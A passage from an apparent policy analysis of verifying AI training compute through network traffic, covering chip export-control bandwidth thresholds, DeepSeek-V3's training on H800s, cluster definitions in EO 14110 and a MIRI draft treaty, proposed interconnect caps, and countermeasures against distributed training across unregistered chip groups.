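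In a shared cloud, the records can also identify customers. Alibaba's sample data, described on the SkeletonHunter project page, comes from test messages rather than training traffic, but it includes a customer identifier, the addresses of both containers and the serial numbers of their servers. Alibaba hashed some fields before releasing the data. Liu and colleagues say that examining all packets and connections would show most accurately who communicates with whom, but would add very high overhead and might create privacy problems.

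Replacing addresses with consistent pseudonyms would protect customers' names while still letting a verifier group accelerators into jobs. It wouldn't hide the configuration, because the pattern of which accelerators communicate with each other would stay the same. The committed-plan proposal protects more, since the auditor sees fingerprints and proofs, from which it could infer only the number of layers and the approximate scale of the model.

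A simpler compromise would be a device that analyzes the flow records on site and reports only each job's size, replica count and step count. The verifier would then have to trust the device's analysis. The Alibaba results are limited evidence that such an analysis would be trustworthy, because Alibaba was monitoring its own network, already knew which cards belonged to each job and had a strong incentive to get the right answer.

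## Bandwidth limits in law and in proposed agreements

Regulators can avoid most of the work of interpreting byte totals and flow records by setting a bandwidth limit and checking only whether a chip or data center exceeds it. US rules have used such limits since 2022. Several proposed agreements would go further and slow the links between groups of accelerators enough to make large training runs impractical.

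Interconnect limits can apply to three quantities. Capacity is the most a link could carry, rate is what it carries now, and cumulative volume is everything it has carried so far. In the Llama configuration with 128 replicas, each accelerator's scale-out port can carry 50 gigabytes per second but sends about 2.2 on average, or about 190 terabytes a day. The US rules concern capacity, while most of the proposals limit the rate. None of them limits cumulative volume, which is what a byte meter would record.

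### The 600-gigabyte criterion

In October 2022, the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The main restriction applied only to chips whose links could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, and whose "processing performance" was at least 4,800. This score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value. For example, a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores exactly 4,800.

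The rule used the highest speeds that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, so nobody had to measure anything. The link condition counted all of the chip's inputs and outputs except connections to volatile memory, which holds data only while the power is on. A complete byte meter would have to include and exclude almost the same connections.

Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 for the Chinese market. Both have 400 gigabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth, compared with 600 for the A100 and 900 for the H100, but they do AI arithmetic as fast as the originals. The table shows each chip's combined NVLink and PCIe bandwidth and how the 2022 rule and its 2023 replacement apply to it.

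| Chip | Processing performance | Link capacity, both directions (GB/s) | Restricted in 2022 | Restricted in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 664 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 464 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,840 | 1,028 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,840 | 528 | No | Yes |

Slower links reduce training speed by proportionally less than they reduce bandwidth. In the Llama configuration, an H100 needs 0.53 seconds per step to send its tensor traffic over NVLink, and an H800 would need 1.18 seconds. Even if the chips did nothing else during the transfer, each step would take only about 11 percent longer. A chip could therefore fall well below the link limit and still be nearly as good for training.

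The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) dropped the link condition from the main restriction. The restriction now covered chips with a processing performance of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 if their performance density (performance divided by chip area) was at least 5.92. A second tier covered somewhat weaker data center chips, which exporters could send to China only after notifying the government. The Bureau explained that chips below the old limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications." According to Export Compliance Daily, an official said the density test was meant to stop companies from combining many smaller chips to reach a similar performance.

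Link capacity remained a criterion in a less restrictive part of the rules. The 2022 text also created a category for chips with links of at least 150 gigabytes per second or a speed of at least 8 trillion operations per second, and the 2023 rule left the link figure in place. The controls on this category apply to exports to countries such as Iran, Syria and North Korea. The government has continued to adjust the main restriction. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) corrected it in February 2025, a month after a broader rule on the checks companies must make.

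### DeepSeek-V3 on slower links

The best-known model trained on these chips is DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's engineers describe in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) how they trained it on 2,048 H800s and adapted the model to the hardware. They avoided tensor parallelism because the slower NVLink would have hurt it most. *DeepSeek V3 ISCA* (2025) notes that each server had several fast InfiniBand cards, which partly made up for the reduced NVLink bandwidth. DeepSeek sent tokens to their experts in an 8-bit format, which halved the volume of that transfer, and returned the results in 16 bits to preserve accuracy.

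DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million H800 GPU hours at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. This estimate excludes earlier research and failed experiments. The run used about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold.

It's hard to say how much the link limit hindered DeepSeek, since nobody has trained the same model on H100s for comparison. The limit didn't prevent a large and efficient run, but it may have changed the traffic a byte meter would have recorded. Without tensor traffic, a verifier would have had to estimate the run's compute from expert traffic, which requires different information about the model. A limit on one kind of link can therefore make a meter's readings harder to interpret, because developers redesign their training around the limit.

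### Bandwidth as part of the definition of a cluster

According to Ansari, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report computing clusters with more than 10^20 operations per second and networking of 100 gigabits per second. Reaching 10^20 operations per second in a 16-bit format takes about 100,000 H100s. The bandwidth condition helped define which chips belonged to one cluster, so a company with the same number of chips scattered among unconnected offices would not have to report them.

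According to Rahman, the proposed rule for carrying out the order set the bandwidth figure at 300 gigabits per second. Either figure would cover an ordinary H100 cluster with 400-gigabit ports. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone could learn much from it.

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, sets a much lower bandwidth threshold. It would require owners to register any group of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work on something together. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) says the drafters wanted a threshold below the speed of AI hardware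 but above almost any internet connection outside a data center, so that ordinary people would never break the rule by accident.

The 25-gigabit figure is a poor guide to whether two sites could train a model together. Participants in the Covenant-72B run had download speeds of at most 500 megabits per second, a fiftieth of the treaty's figure, and upload speeds well below that. The draft's third condition, on chips networked to work together, covers such runs, but an inspector would have to prove from the traffic or the software that the chips were cooperating, which is harder than checking capacity.

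### The fixed set and the 1-megabit cap

The remaining proposals would require operators to slow the links. The idea comes from the 2024 RAND paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, which called it a "fixed set". As Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe it, a small number of chips would have fast connections to one another but could not easily be networked with any others. The manufacturer would build the restriction into the chips. Rahman notes that no current hardware has this restriction and that many chips already in use lack the firmware needed to add it.

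Rahman also expects a fixed set of chips to block low-communication training between groups, but that depends on how slow the outside connection is. A chip that can't make fast connections outside its set might still have an ordinary network connection, which was enough for Covenant-72B. To block such runs, the restriction would need a low numerical limit on all outside traffic.

Scher and Thiergart calculated a bandwidth limit and proposed enforcing it with network equipment that operators could add to existing data centers. They started from the 131 gigabytes per second that a group of 128 H100s sends in their Llama example. If developers synchronized 100 times less often and made each exchange 100 times smaller, the group would send 8.1 gigabytes every 620 seconds, or 13.1 megabytes per second.

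Inference on the same group needs about 85 kilobytes per second, so a workable cap has to lie between that and what training needs. Scher and Thiergart wanted to slow even training that communicates this little about a hundredfold, so they chose a cap of 125 kilobytes per second (1 megabit per second) in each direction, about 1.5 times what inference needs. Under that cap, a two-month run would take about 17 years if communication were the only limit.

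Covenant-72B, the largest public run of this kind, provides a rough check on the assumed 10,000-fold reduction in traffic. Each participant sent about 2,200 times less data than it would have by sending an uncompressed two-byte gradient at every step. That is still more than four times as much as the calculation assumes. Methods can therefore improve somewhat before the cap becomes too loose, but the margin is small given how quickly they have improved.

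Scher and Thiergart also checked pipeline parallelism between groups. With a model width of only 5,000, a link of 125 kilobytes per second could carry the two-byte activations for 12.5 tokens per second. Compressing the activations 100-fold would raise this to 1,250 tokens per second, while Meta's Llama run processed about 2.6 million.

The cap also creates a problem for inference, because loading Llama 3.1 405B through a 1-megabit-per-second link would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a physical switch that the operator could turn from slow to fast for a short time, perhaps once every 48 hours. Cameras and inspectors would check its position. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that the operator first load the model onto a server the verifier trusts, so the verifier can confirm what is going into the group. They recommend a default cap of 1 to 10 megabits per second, negotiable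 if an operator needs more for inference, and their two-server prototype used a limit within that range.

The limit works only if every outside connection is slow, so inspectors would also have to look for wireless equipment. A 5G phone connection, at about 500 megabits per second, is 500 times faster than the cap. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting each group in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. They rate the whole approach as highly feasible within two years, because it uses mostly existing technology and inspectors never have to see the developer's code, data or model.

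### Lucid Computing's 1-gigabit cap

Lucid Computing proposes a cap a thousand times higher. Each rack of 72 Nvidia accelerators could send and receive 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) per second, averaged over a minute. The design has the narrower aim of deterring anyone from training a model much larger than the largest in use today. It assumes that the largest current model has 6 trillion parameters and seeks to prevent the training of one with 60 trillion.

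Bandwidth limits constrain training largely because a large model doesn't fit in one rack's memory. Lucid Computing estimates that training a 60-trillion-parameter model takes about 480 terabytes of memory even with compact number formats, and a rack has 13.5 terabytes of fast memory. One copy of the model would therefore fill 36 racks. Synchronizing copies less often wouldn't avoid the limit, because the racks holding each copy would still have to exchange activations for every token.

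In that exchange, each token crosses all 35 boundaries between the 36 racks once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass. At a width of 16,384 and two bytes per value, each crossing moves about 33 kilobytes, so each token requires 2.3 megabytes in total. A rack limited to 125 megabytes per second could support about 55 tokens per second. Without the cap it could process 12,000 per second, so the cap would make training about 220 times slower.

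A second restriction would slow training further by sending all requests to the racks through a router that picks a rack at random. This suits inference because every rack holds the same model, but in pipeline training most activations would arrive at a rack that doesn't have the next layers. Lucid Computing estimates that the two measures together would slow training at least 350-fold and more likely 1,000- to 10,000-fold. These figures come from the same AI-generated appendix as its traffic estimates. They also depend on auditors, rather than the operator, deciding which racks each router serves.

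### Why the caps differ a thousandfold

Scher and Thiergart's cap allows about 1.5 times the bandwidth they think inference needs, and Lucid Computing's allows about twice what it thinks inference needs. These ratios are similar, and the proposals differ mainly in their estimates of the bandwidth needed.

| Step in the calculation | Scher and Thiergart | Lucid Computing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
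| Tokens read per second by one group | 40,000 | 450,000 | 11 |
| Bytes per token of text | 2.1 | 4 | 1.9 |
| Allowance for encryption and web protocols | None | 3-fold | 3 |
| Allowance for images | None | 11-fold | 11 |
| Margin above the estimated need | 1.5-fold | 2.1-fold | 1.4 |

Multiplying the ratios gives about 1,000. The first ratio comes mostly from faster hardware, since the newer rack reads eleven times as many tokens with 72 accelerators as Scher and Thiergart assumed for 128. The allowance for images contributes just as much, so a text-only service could operate under a far lower cap than one that accepts photographs. Any agreement that set a fixed cap would need frequent revision, and an operator could reasonably argue for a higher cap whenever its customers started sending a new kind of data.

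Lucid Computing can set a higher cap because the model it wants to prevent doesn't fit in a rack. The cap is much weaker against smaller models. The economical training run that Scher and Thiergart wanted to stop needs 13.1 megabytes per second, about a tenth of Lucid Computing's cap. A newer rack would finish its steps perhaps five or six times faster than 128 H100s and need proportionally more bandwidth, but still less than the cap. Lucid Computing says it makes no claims about models that fit in one rack, though it expects the cap and router together to keep such runs from spreading efficiently over many racks. Based on Scher and Thiergart's figures, the cap alone would not prevent that.

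Neither cap limits what happens inside a group. At the pace of Meta's Llama run, 128 H100s would need about six years to perform 10^25 operations with no outside traffic. At the speed Lucid Computing reports, its 72-accelerator rack would need about 13 months. A group too slow to matter in 2024 can come close to a legal threshold in a year on newer hardware, so the group size would need revising along with the cap.

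The next table puts the limits side by side in bytes.

| Limit | In bytes per second | Quantity | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 chip rule | 600 GB | Capacity, both directions | One chip |
| Executive Order 14110 | 12.5 GB | Capacity | Network within a cluster |
| MIRI draft treaty | 3.1 GB | Capacity | All links between servers |
| Lucid Computing | 125 MB | Rate, each direction | 72 accelerators |
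| Scher and Thiergart | 125 KB | Rate, each direction | 128 accelerators |

The largest figure is nearly 5 million times the smallest, but the figures serve different purposes. The first identifies powerful chips, the next two identify groups of chips that must be reported or registered, and the caps are meant to make training slow.

### Groups of chips too small to register

All of these limits depend on the authorities knowing where the chips are. In a simulation based on published experiments, Rahman found that developers could exceed the compute thresholds in current laws by connecting many groups of chips that are each too small to need registration. The largest real run of this kind used about 1% of the compute simulated at the upper end, so the exact costs are uncertain, but Rahman considers the general conclusion robust.

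Rahman doesn't recommend capping internet bandwidth in response. He rates such caps as effective against private groups but not against states, and describes the burden on everyone else as extreme, since hidden sites could use the same connections as homes and offices. He rates monitoring internet traffic for signs of training even lower, because most traffic is encrypted and the volumes involved are ordinary. These ratings don't count against the caps described above. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that they studied links inside a known data center, which an operator can make far slower than a normal internet connection. Rahman instead asked whether regulators could safely ignore chips that have only a normal connection.

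The countermeasures Rahman does recommend mostly involve finding the chips. One is a registry that records who owns each chip and when it changes hands. Distributed training is less efficient than training in one place, so it needs more chips, and a registry covering most of the world's supply would make the extra ones hard to obtain. Future chips could also prove their location by answering signed messages from servers at known places. A signal can't travel faster than light, so the delay before the reply arrives sets a maximum distance between chip and server. Many older chips couldn't do this, and they will remain useful for years.

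Rewards for whistleblowers would work better against a scattered operation than a concentrated one, because every additional site needs people to install and maintain the equipment. Rahman models the rewards on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. Short-notice inspections have a precedent in nuclear arms control, where the United States and Russia each carried out up to 18 a year. Finding one training site could expose the rest. Auditors could also trace the spending, since a large run needs hardware worth millions or even billions of dollars.

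The last recommendation changes the definition of a group of chips that must be registered. MIRI's draft counted only computing speed, which left out older chips that are slow but have a lot of memory. MIRI has since added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. Groups below the limit can hold only smaller models, so a hidden run would need about five times as many sites. MIRI says this nearly doubles the cost of evasion, while Rahman's paper puts the increase at roughly 50 percent for a run of 10^25 operations. The added cost probably matters less than the larger number of sites where someone could notice the chips.

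A byte meter also depends on chip registration. It measures traffic only on the chip that carries it, and nobody would read a meter on an unregistered chip.

### Capping traffic and counting it

A cap is much easier to interpret than a meter, because one only has to check whether traffic stayed below the limit. The operator can encrypt everything that passes through the limiting device. Sarbakysh and Moskvin add that people without a technical background can understand the rule, which could help win political support for it.

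This simplicity burdens the operator. In Lucid Computing's design, each rack may only answer requests. When a model needs to search the web or run a program, software outside the rack has to do it and send the result back in a new request. Because the router picks a rack at random for each request, the new one must include the whole conversation so far. Lucid Computing calls these restrictions the most burdensome part of the design for developers. They would especially disrupt researchers, who debug programs interactively and fine-tune models. A meter would not restrict any of this work.

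Caps also slow training without limiting the total, so a developer with enough patience or enough chips could still accumulate the operations that a law is concerned with. Sarbakysh and Moskvin don't consider this a major problem if the slowdown is a hundredfold, and for a single run that seems right. It would become a major problem if new training methods needed less communication than the cap assumes, because the cap would fail while traffic stayed below the limit. Reinforcement learning may already be such a method. A cumulative meter would at least keep a record of the exchanges, which a verifier could reinterpret once the new methods were known.

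A government that left a treaty could undo a bandwidth limit by replacing slow network equipment with fast equipment, and would have a training cluster again. Scher and Thiergart see this as an advantage, because countries may be more willing to accept a restriction they can reverse, but also as a weakness if the agreement has to last for decades.

According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Anthropic already limits outgoing bandwidth to make its models harder to steal. The same equipment might also be used to restrict distributed training, but the limits would differ. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a link that takes ten hours to send a full set of gradients. That could be slow enough to discourage training, which has to repeat the transfer many times, but it might not stop a thief, who needs to copy the model only once.

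A verifier could also use byte meters to check compliance with a bandwidth cap without slowing any link. At 1 megabit per second, a group may send 10.8 gigabytes a day, so a higher daily reading would show that the operator had broken the limit. In their prototype, Sarbakysh and Moskvin found alerts based on hourly volume more reliable than alerts based on the momentary rate, which fluctuates a lot. The verifier would have to choose the measurement period carefully, because a short one would trigger an alert at every model load, while a long one would allow bursts that a physical cap would have prevented. Using a meter this way avoids the hardest step in the original proposal, which is converting bytes into operations.

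A bandwidth cap works only where the rules forbid large-scale training altogether, as they might in a data center that its operator has declared inference-only. The European and Californian laws allow large training runs and attach duties to them. A cap strict enough to be useful would stop runs that these laws permit, including runs well below their thresholds, so a regulator enforcing the laws would still need an estimate of how much training took place.
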